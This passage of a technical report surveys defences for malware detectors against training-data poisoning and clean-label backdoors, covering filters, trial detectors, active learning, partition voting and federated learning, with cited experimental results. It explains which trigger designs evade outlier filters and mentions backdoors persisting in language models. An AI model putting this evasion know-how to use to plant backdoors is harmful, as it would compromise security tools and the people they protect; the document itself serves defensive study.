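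Comparisons like these require the trusted set itself to be clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, review defences for image classifiers that rely on 100 to 10,000 verified examples. They cite research in which five such defences failed when planted images made up less than 1% of the trusted set. One failed with a single planted image among 100. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the planted images that had subtle changes and correct labels.

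By the rule of three, if a vendor's inspectors recognise every planted sample, 300 random checks that find none support a claim that less than 1% of the set is planted. If the inspectors recognise only 14% of planted samples, the same claim requires about 2,100 checks that find none. Malware analysts may do better or worse than people looking at pictures.

Some vendors also use drift detectors, which flag files that differ from the training data so that analysts can look at them. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, together with a malware detector. In their setup, analysts examined the 500 most unusual files from one month, about 8% of the 6,212 Windows files in that test. The attack succeeded only if marked malware passed as benign and stayed out of those 500.

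Checking the data with CADE made poisoning harder. CADE uses a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It measures how far each compressed file lies from the centre of each class. As the number of planted samples grew, the network had to tell them apart, and it moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the benign class, so planting more samples could lower the attack's overall success.

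In the experiment, the vendor also added the most unusual files to its next training set, which is a common use of drift detectors. A planted sample then has to look unusual to be selected, while malware containing the same trigger has to look ordinary. The researchers avoided this difficulty by assuming that the attacker's samples were always selected, so a real attack might be harder than theirs.

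### Filtering out suspicious files

Filters search the new data for planted samples without being given the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes them as based on the idea that planted samples must differ from other training data to have any effect. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on their own backdoors.

An isolation forest looks for outliers by building many trees. To build each tree, it picks a feature and a cut-off value at random, divides the files into those above and below the cut-off, and repeats this within each group until every file is alone. A file with unusual values tends to be alone after fewer divisions than a typical file. The filter averages each file's number of divisions over all the trees and discards the files with the lowest averages.

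Severi and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a clustering method that groups densely packed files, because planted samples with the same trigger should be close together. They then discarded files with a probability that depended on how well each file fit its group. Their settings required at least 3,000 files per group, so 1,500 planted files couldn't form a group of their own.

Spectral signatures look for a direction in which the data are stretched. If μ is the average file and *v* is the direction in which the files vary most, each file gets the score

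*((x − μ) · v)²*

The filter discards the files with the highest scores, here the top 15%. It works if the planted samples lie far out along *v*, but goodware is so varied that *v* may be unrelated to the attack.

All three filters used only the 32 most important features. When the isolation forest used every feature, it caught about 1% of the planted samples, because differences in a few features are hard to detect among thousands of others. The restriction helps only if the attacker also chose important features.

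The table shows the results for LightGBM with 6,000 planted samples and the realistic 17-feature triggers. Before filtering, the detector caught 59% of malware marked with rare values and 83% of malware marked with the blended trigger.

| Filter | Trigger | Planted samples removed | Goodware removed | Planted share of discarded files | Marked malware caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
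| Isolation forest | Rare values | 6,000 | 11,184 | 34.9% | 99% |
| Isolation forest | Blended | 204 | 8,927 | 2.2% | 84% |
| Clustering | Rare values | 3,825 | 102,251 | 3.6% | 74% |
| Clustering | Blended | 1,607 | 115,282 | 1.4% | 84% |
| Spectral signatures | Rare values | 962 | 45,000 | 2.1% | 71% |
| Spectral signatures | Blended | 328 | 45,000 | 0.7% | 79% |

Planted samples made up about 2% of the benign class, so if a filter discarded benign files at random, about 2% of the discarded files would also be planted. Compared with that baseline, the isolation forest did very well against the rare-value trigger, removing every planted sample and less than 4% of the goodware. It did almost as well against a third trigger, removing all 6,000 planted samples and 11,480 good files. Against the blended trigger, it was hardly better than chance.

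Clustering discarded more than a third of the goodware, and neither clustering nor spectral signatures did much better than chance in any row. The discarded goodware is probably not a random sample, because outlier filters tend to remove rare programs, which a detector needs in its training data to avoid false alarms. Quarantining the discarded files is safer for a vendor than deleting them.

In these experiments, the blended trigger was hard to find but also fairly weak. Newer attacks can be both strong and hard to find. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack at a poisoning rate of 1% on parts of the 2018 version of EMBER and of EMBER2024. They compared putting the trigger into random goodware with putting it into goodware that resembles malware. The table gives the share of marked malware that a clean detector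 caught but the poisoned one missed, along with the share of planted samples that an isolation forest found:

| Trigger values | Dataset | Missed: random goodware | Missed: malware-like goodware | Planted samples found: malware-like goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | EMBER 2018 | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Rare | EMBER2024 | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended, as in Severi and colleagues | EMBER 2018 | 47% | 87% | 0% |
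| Blended, as in Severi and colleagues | EMBER2024 | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| New method that favours co-occurring values | EMBER 2018 | 29% | 79% | 1% |
| New method that favours co-occurring values | EMBER2024 | 11% | 99% | 10% |

Clustering and spectral signatures also found far fewer planted samples with the new method than with rare values. Each result comes from three runs, which sometimes varied a lot. Utomo and colleagues edited feature values directly instead of building working programs, so a real attacker might do worse. Still, a vendor can no longer assume that a trigger its filters miss will be weak.

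Some later defences rely less on outliers. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, describes one for network traffic that needs no trusted set. The defence reduces about 1,100 features to the four most important and clusters the benign records. It treats the largest cluster as clean and trains a model on it and all the malicious records. It then adds the clusters that the model classifies most easily, retrains, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the clusters. The vendor either discards the records in the remaining clusters or overwrites their most important features with values from accepted records.

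The researchers tested this on recorded traffic from a botnet, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Without the defence, the backdoor hid 51% to 88% of marked traffic from a boosted-tree detector. Discarding the suspicious clusters reduced that to between 0% and 6%, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.21% and an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.97. Overwriting left the backdoor working on up to 11% of marked traffic but kept F1 at 0.91 or higher. The defence worked less well for neural networks. With the same share of clusters discarded, a neural network's F1 was only 0.46 to 0.65.

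When the trigger imitated normal traffic, 31% to 65% of the planted samples remained in the accepted data, but that trigger is also less effective. An attacker who knows about the defence could use less important features, though this would probably weaken the attack further.

The same study shows that older filters transfer poorly from images to security data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a filter called spectral signatures removed 1,000 records from a neural network's training data. About 54 of these were among the 7,152 planted records, and removing 1,000 records at random would have caught about 50. Another method, which clusters a neural network's internal activity, found none of the planted records.

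### Training a trial detector

Next, the vendor trains one detector with the new batch and one without, and compares them on trusted files. This can reveal widespread wrong labels or broad damage. Engineers should compare thresholds as well as error rates, because mislabelled malware can raise the threshold, as it did for Dolejš and colleagues. They should also list every widely used program that only the new detector flags, because this list would expose an attack on one popular app.

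A clean test set can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its malware happens to contain the trigger. If a share *t* of its *m* malicious files do, the backdoor can cause at most

*m × t*

extra misses. Suppose the test set has 100,000 malicious files and one malicious file in 100,000 contains the trigger. The backdoor then adds one miss at most. The clean LightGBM detector of Severi and colleagues already missed 1,670 files in a test of that size, and chance alone would change such a number by about 40 in either direction.

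Testing on goodware that contains the trigger doesn't reveal a backdoor, since "benign" is the correct verdict for it. Taking test files from the suspicious batch doesn't help either, because the model's verdicts on any planted samples would count as correct and slightly improve the score.

In experiments by Utomo and colleagues on the 2018 version of EMBER, the attacks' success rates ranged from 6% to 99%, while accuracy on ordinary test files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%. No one could have told the weakest attack from the strongest by accuracy alone.

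Engineers can look for a backdoor by adding possible triggers to known malware. They would choose combinations of feature values that are common in the batch's goodware but rare elsewhere, write them into the malware's features, and measure how much of it each detector catches. If the detector trained with the new batch misses far more than the one trained without it, the batch may contain planted samples. Even 100 malware samples would be enough to show a drop as large as the one in the table of filters, where detection fell to 59%. But the engineers have to guess most of the trigger correctly, which is hardest when its values are common in ordinary goodware.

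### Approving or reversing the batch

If the batch passes, someone approves it as a unit and signs the record. If a problem appears later, the vendor reverses the whole batch. GitHub can stop the false warnings by deleting the bad records. A malware vendor also has to retrain, because deleting a file doesn't remove its effect on a detector already trained on it. The vendor should keep the last approved detector ready for use and list the files used to train each version. If it expands rare examples with synthetic variants, the records must link each variant to its original, or some of the attacker's material will remain after the reversal.

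NIST describes a related technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed detector back to its source in the training set. If analysts find malware that the detector should have caught, they can look for benign training files that share its unusual values and check whether those files arrived together. Without provenance records, they might find the planted samples but not who supplied them.

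The vendor should keep confirmed planted samples, because they can help find others. Han and colleagues compared training images with a small verified set of clean and planted examples. In tests of attacks that don't use a trigger, their method found at least 480 of 500 planted images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It also worked against backdoors. However, they tested it only on images, which are easier to compare than programs.

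### Where the official guidance falls short

The NSA guidance recommends checking for anomalies and cleaning the data before every training run, and having suppliers certify that their data contain no known compromised material. The certificate helps assign responsibility, but a supplier can honestly sign it without knowing that the data contain planted samples. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is more cautious and says that existing defences don't always withstand new attacks. NIST reported an error in the document in June 2025 and plans to fix it in a future revision, but the publication page listed no newer edition as of March 2026.

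Part of the NSA guidance could mislead a vendor worried about backdoors. The guidance says that gradual changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest poisoning. This makes sense for attacks that damage the whole detector, but a successful backdoor causes no visible change in performance, and a patient attacker can plant files slowly.

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to make the model "forget" the planted samples if there are few of them, but the experiments on language models give little reason to rely on this. If the vendor adds data by slightly varying existing samples, as the guidance proposes, it should use only files from the trusted set to avoid multiplying planted ones.

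## Training methods that need less data or limit planted samples

Checks before training will miss some planted samples, especially harmless files with correct labels. A vendor can reduce the remaining risk by training on fewer outside files, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant one, or by limiting how much any single file or supplier can change the detector. The two approaches work well together because, when each detector needs less data, the vendor can train more separate detectors from the same pool of files and have them vote on each verdict.

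### Labelling only the most useful files

Vendors need a steady supply of new labels because of drift. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Active learning reduces the labelling work. Software picks the new files whose labels would improve the detector most, and analysts label only those. The simplest rule is to pick the files the detector is least sure about. If *f(x)* is its score for file *x*, from 0 for benign to 1 for malicious, these are the files with the smallest values of

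*|2f(x) − 1|*

This rule may pick hundreds of near-copies of one program that is hard to classify. The BADGE method also selects for variety. It multiplies each file's features by the detector's uncertainty about that file, which puts files with low uncertainty close to zero, and then picks files that lie far apart.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways of choosing files. They combined two versions of EMBER into a stream of 1.5 million Windows files and trained a random forest on the first month. Each month after that, they tested the detector on the new files, gave it the labels for a fixed share of them and retrained it. Its average F1, at a false-positive rate of 1%, was 0.663 without any retraining and 0.914 with every label:

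| Share of new files labelled | Random choice | Least certain files | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.767 | 0.683 | 0.783 |
| 2% | 0.814 | 0.714 | 0.819 |
| 5% | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.865 |
| 10% | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.903 |

Minnei and colleagues conclude that active learning can cut labelling costs by up to 90%. Labelling a random 10% of the files achieved 80% of the possible improvement, while choosing them with BADGE, an active-learning method, achieved 96%, so most of the saving doesn't depend on how the files are selected. With very few labels, picking the files the model was least certain about was worse than picking at random.

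Retraining helped less on Android apps. A linear model scored 0.800 without retraining and 0.854 when retrained with every label. Retraining with 10% of the labels, chosen by BADGE, raised the score to 0.863, but retraining with a random 1% lowered it to 0.785.

Labelling ten per cent of the EMBER files means nearly 150,000 labels, or about three years of work for one analyst at two and a quarter minutes each. The experiment used the dataset's own labels instead of asking analysts. EMBER leaves out files that a moderate number of antivirus engines flagged, so the uncertain files in a real feed would probably be harder to label. *Trident* (2026) describes active learning as effective but slow and costly because of the labelling work. *SEED* (2026) tests smaller budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month, and an analyst working at the same pace could label 250 files in under ten hours.

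A vendor can avoid using analysts by letting the detector label the files it is most confident about. When Minnei and colleagues used these pseudo-labels alone, F1 on EMBER fell to between 0.546 and 0.609 because the detector learned from its own mistakes. Pseudo-labels helped only when analysts also labelled a small share of the files, less than about 2%. *ADAPT* (2025) reports better results with a different method of pseudo-labelling, but it too concludes that a detector may eventually need real labels. Pseudo-labels also make it easy for attackers to add planted samples to the training set, because nobody looks at a sample that the detector confidently accepts.

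Active learning has analysts label only a small share of files, but those files may include a disproportionate number of planted samples. Suppose a batch of 600,000 files contains 6,000 planted ones and analysts label 60,000. A random choice would include about 600 planted samples, or 1% of the files chosen. But Utomo and colleagues got their best results by putting triggers into goodware that resembles malware, and active learning tends to select such files because the detector is unsure about them. In the worst case, analysts would receive all 6,000 planted files and correctly label them benign, and the planted share would be 10%.

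Fresh labels can help a detector recover from cruder attacks. *RPAL* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2023) followed poisoned Android detectors through later rounds of active learning and found that they could again perform as well as an unpoisoned detector. Recovery took longer at higher poisoning rates and depended heavily on the features and the data. The test measured overall performance, so it doesn't show that a backdoor would disappear.

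### Pretraining, altered copies and single samples

In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled files. Engineers hide pieces of a program's code, or cut the code off at some point, and train the model to predict the missing code. They then train it on a smaller labelled set to separate malware from goodware.

In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on just over 800,000 Windows programs, then trained them to detect malware with 25,000 labelled files and tested them on 8,000 newer ones. Pretraining improved results by an average of 1.1% across malware detection and two other tasks. The largest gain was 28.6 percentage points, but that model was 50.0% accurate without pretraining, which is no better than guessing.

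Mamba was the better of the two model designs. Without pretraining, the Mamba models detected malware with 81.0% to 95.1% accuracy, depending on the version. With pretraining, they reached 95.7% to 97.3%. But MalConv, an established and much faster network, reached 97.0% without pretraining. Pretraining seems to make up for a shortage of labels in large models, but it hasn't yet produced a clearly better detector.

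Pretraining also reintroduces outside data. Nearly all of the files that Kurlandski and colleagues collected came from SOREL-20M, a fixed dataset that attackers can no longer add to. But a vendor that downloads a pretrained model has to trust files it may never see. The experiments on language models suggest that later training on clean data wouldn't necessarily remove a backdoor from that model.

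Augmentation gives a vendor more training examples by altering copies of the files it already has. *CITADEL* (2025) randomly flips some of a file's yes-or-no features and blanks out others, then trains a detector on lightly and heavily altered versions. This is quick, but some of the new feature combinations may not match any working program. Augmentation also adds altered copies of any planted sample among the originals.

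At the start of an outbreak, a vendor may have just one sample of the malware. Trend Micro's *A Machine Learning Model for Detecting Malware Outbreaks* describes a 2019 test of detection under these conditions. The researchers ran 2,855 malicious Mac programs in a sandbox and recorded the system functions each one called. Experts grouped the programs into 353 distinct patterns based on similar sequences of calls. The researchers trained a neural network on one sample of each pattern, as if it were the first from a new outbreak, and tested whether the network matched other malware to the right sample. The network caught 99.1% of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

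These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the experts had formed the groups from the same call sequences that the network used. The method also can't find an outbreak until someone has identified the first sample. More recent work, such as *Leveraging intelligent multimodal fusion for few-shot malware classification* (2026), combines records of a program's behaviour with an image made from its bytes.

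A detector that learns from one sample depends on that sample's label being correct. If an attacker has got a harmless app labelled as malware and the detector learns from it, the detector will flag similar harmless apps. Still, a vendor can have an expert spend ten hours analysing one file, which would be impractical for each of 600,000.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a training method with a provable limit on what planted samples can do:

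1. Compute a hash of each training file and its label, divide it by *k* and use the remainder to assign the file to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all *k* models on each new file.
4. Return the verdict that gets the most votes.

Each training file is assigned to a part by a hash of that file alone, so adding or removing other files never moves it to a different part. A planted file therefore enters only one part and can change at most one model's vote.

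Suppose *a* models call a file malicious and *b* call it benign. If an attacker changes one vote from malicious to benign, the lead shrinks by two, so after *m* planted files it is at least

*a − b − 2m*

If a tie counts as benign, the malicious verdict stands as long as this lead is at least one. The file can therefore tolerate

*m = (a − b − 1) ÷ 2*

planted samples, rounded down. The proof also covers an attacker who removes files. Altering a file counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one file and adding another.

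If each model needs 10,000 files, a training set of 600,000 can be split into 60 parts. A unanimous malicious verdict then withstands up to 29 planted files. A vote of 50 to 10 withstands up to 19, and a vote of 31 to 29 withstands none. The 1% attack by Severi and colleagues used 6,000 planted files, about 200 times the 29-file maximum. The hash would put roughly 100 of them in each part, so 1% of every model's training data would be poisoned, the same rate as for a single detector trained on all the files.

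An attacker would probably need far more than 30 files in practice, because the proof assumes that one planted file can change the vote of a model trained on 10,000. How many more depends on whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of planted samples or a fixed share. If a backdoor takes 250 samples per model, as in the language-model experiments, the attacker has to plant 250 in each of 30 parts, or 7,500 in total, compared with 250 without voting. If it takes 1% of a model's training files, the attacker needs only 100 in each of 30 parts, or 3,000 in total, compared with 6,000 without voting. Voting therefore helps most when a backdoor needs a fixed number of samples, which is also when adding clean data helps least. The 3,000-file attack requires the attacker to choose which parts the files go to, and the vendor can prevent that by including a secret key in the hash.

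The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes adding the trigger to malware doesn't fool models trained without poisoned data. If it does, the attack is ordinary evasion, which the vote's guarantee doesn't cover.

### Why needing less data strengthens the guarantee

With *N* training files and *n* files per model, there are *N*/*n* parts, so the guarantee can't exceed about

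*N ÷ 2n*

This has the same form as the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. If each model needs only 5,000 files instead of 10,000, the vendor can train 120 models, and a unanimous malicious verdict holds against up to 59 planted files. The vendor would need 12,001 models, with about 50 files each, to guarantee protection against 6,000 planted files.

Wang and colleagues tested this relationship with augmentation, using ready-made sets of image changes and training the models for longer. The models matched their earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, and with a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs. They then split the training data into correspondingly more parts. At similar accuracy, the number of planted images that the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

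Both are image datasets, and the gains may not carry over to malware. A slightly altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a random change to a program may break it. A vendor that uses augmentation with voting should make the altered copies after dividing the files into parts, because otherwise copies of one planted sample could reach many models.

Pretraining can also reduce the data each model needs. Levine and Feizi tested a version in which all the models share what they learn from the unlabelled images, but each gets the labels for only one part of the data. With 50 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.16% to 90.89%. This version guarantees protection only against changed labels and assumes that the images are clean, so it wouldn't stop a clean-label backdoor. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*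 (2022) combines pretrained models with a related voting method. Its guarantee covers changes to the labelled training examples, but not anything an attacker planted in the pretraining data.

### What voting costs

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so it makes more mistakes. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which the vote was still provably correct for half of the test images:

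| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On harder tasks, splitting the training data into more parts can weaken the guarantee as well as the accuracy, because poorly trained models rarely agree by a wide margin. Malware detection may well be such a task, since one of Illes's detectors missed most malware when trained on only a few thousand files.

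A simple majority vote may also cause far more false alarms than a vendor can tolerate. The vendor could instead block a file only when at least 55 of the 60 models call it malicious. Six planted samples could then let through malware that all 60 models recognise, whereas blocking a harmless file that no model flags would take at least 55. The vendor could also keep the majority rule and make each model require stronger evidence before flagging a file, but then fewer models would flag any given piece of malware.

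Accuracy drops most on rare families. If the training set has 20 examples of a family, at most 20 of the 60 models train on one, too few to outvote the rest. The vendor can reduce this loss by giving its trusted files to every model and dividing up only the outside files. The guarantee still holds for planted outside files if the trusted files are clean. This doesn't help with a family that appears only in the outside files, and such families are often why the vendor wanted those files.

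Researchers have since improved on the basic method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example to train several models, assigned in a planned pattern, which can strengthen the guarantee. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022) tested a provable defence that covers attacks with and without a trigger, using malware data as well as images.

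### Limits on each source

A vendor can also limit what each source contributes, for example by capping the number of files per uploader. However, an attacker can evade the cap with extra accounts, and the cap also discards good files from the most productive sources.

The vendor can instead keep all the files and give outside ones less weight in training. At a weight of 0.1, ten outside files count as much as one trusted file. In the simple detector used earlier to explain backdoors, 6,000 planted samples gave the trigger a weight of −8.7. Reducing each to a tenth changes that to

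*ln(1 ÷ 601) ≈ −6.4*

Giving untrusted files less weight in training works better against wrong labels than against a planted trigger. Correctly labelled trusted files can outweigh the wrong labels, but no trusted malware contains the trigger, so the model still treats it as strong evidence that a file is harmless.

They also reduce the value of the honest outside files. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as

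*(Σw)² ÷ Σw²*

where *w* is the weight of each file. For 100,000 trusted files and 900,000 outside files at a weight of 0.1, this gives about 331,000 instead of a million. If a rare family has 20 examples and all of them come from outside, they count as two.

Voting can limit each source's influence more strictly if the vendor assigns files to parts by hashing the uploader's name instead of the file. Each uploader then influences only one model, however many files they send. If the 6,000 planted files came from 12 accounts, they could change at most 12 of 60 votes, and a unanimous malicious verdict would become 48 to 12 at worst. The guarantee is now stated in hostile accounts instead of planted files, so it depends on how hard it is to open 30 accounts and on accurate provenance records. Accuracy may also fall, because files from one source tend to be alike and models trained on different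 sources would probably disagree more often. DREBIN, for example, did much worse on apps from markets it hadn't seen in training.

### Federated learning

Some companies can't share files because of privacy or copyright. Federated learning lets them train a model together without moving the files. A server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on its own files and returns the changes, which the server averages before starting the next round. Averaging suits neural networks better than LightGBM, because decision trees have no matching parameters to average.

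The files stay private, but the server can't inspect them to remove duplicates, recheck labels or filter out files with a shared trigger. It has to rely on each participant to do this. Honest participants that buy the same public feed may all have the same planted samples and send updates that contain the same backdoor.

*GShield* (2025) describes participants who attack the model by manipulating either their training data or the updates they return. With 100 equal participants, averaging reduces each one's influence to 1%, but an attacker can cancel that out by multiplying its update by 100. The server therefore has to limit the size of updates or reject unusual ones. GShield relies on an attack-free initial phase to learn what normal updates look like, so an attacker present from the start could distort what it learns.

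*FIDELIS* (2025) uses a separate model to judge participants' updates. It reports that, in a test on images with 5% to 45% malicious participants, accuracy stayed high until 35% were malicious. The separate model detected 95% to 100% of malicious updates for most of the training, but its F1 score was mostly between 0.70 and 0.75. If both figures cover the same updates, about four in ten of the updates it rejected came from honest participants. In malware detection, those participants might be the companies with the most unusual and useful files. Tests on images don't reliably show how much accuracy a malware detector would lose.

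### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Data needed | Protection against planted samples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Labels for about 10% of new files in the EMBER test | Fewer get in, unless they resemble files the detector is unsure about | Analysts' time |
| Pseudo-labels | Few or no new labels | None; planted samples can enter unseen | F1 on EMBER fell by at least 0.05 when used alone |
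| Pretraining | 800,000 unlabelled and 25,000 labelled files in one experiment | None against samples planted in the pretraining data | About ten times the computing time of the labelled training |
| Augmentation | A quarter to a half of the usual data on images | None alone; doubled or tripled the voting guarantee on images | Longer training; altered copies may be unrealistic |
| Single-sample detection | One sample per outbreak | None; a single wrong label can cause false alarms | A sandbox run for each file |
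| Voting, divided by file | Enough for every model, such as 60 × 10,000 files | Up to 29 planted files for a unanimous malicious verdict | Lower accuracy, especially on rare families; 60 models to run |
| Voting, divided by source | The same, from many sources with reliable records | Up to 29 hostile sources for a unanimous malicious verdict | More disagreement between models |
| Caps and lower weights | More files for the same effective sample | Limits each account; weak against a trigger found in no trusted file | Loss of good outside data |
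| Federated learning | Files that stay with each participant | None by itself; the server must also screen updates | Nobody can check all the files; honest updates may be rejected |
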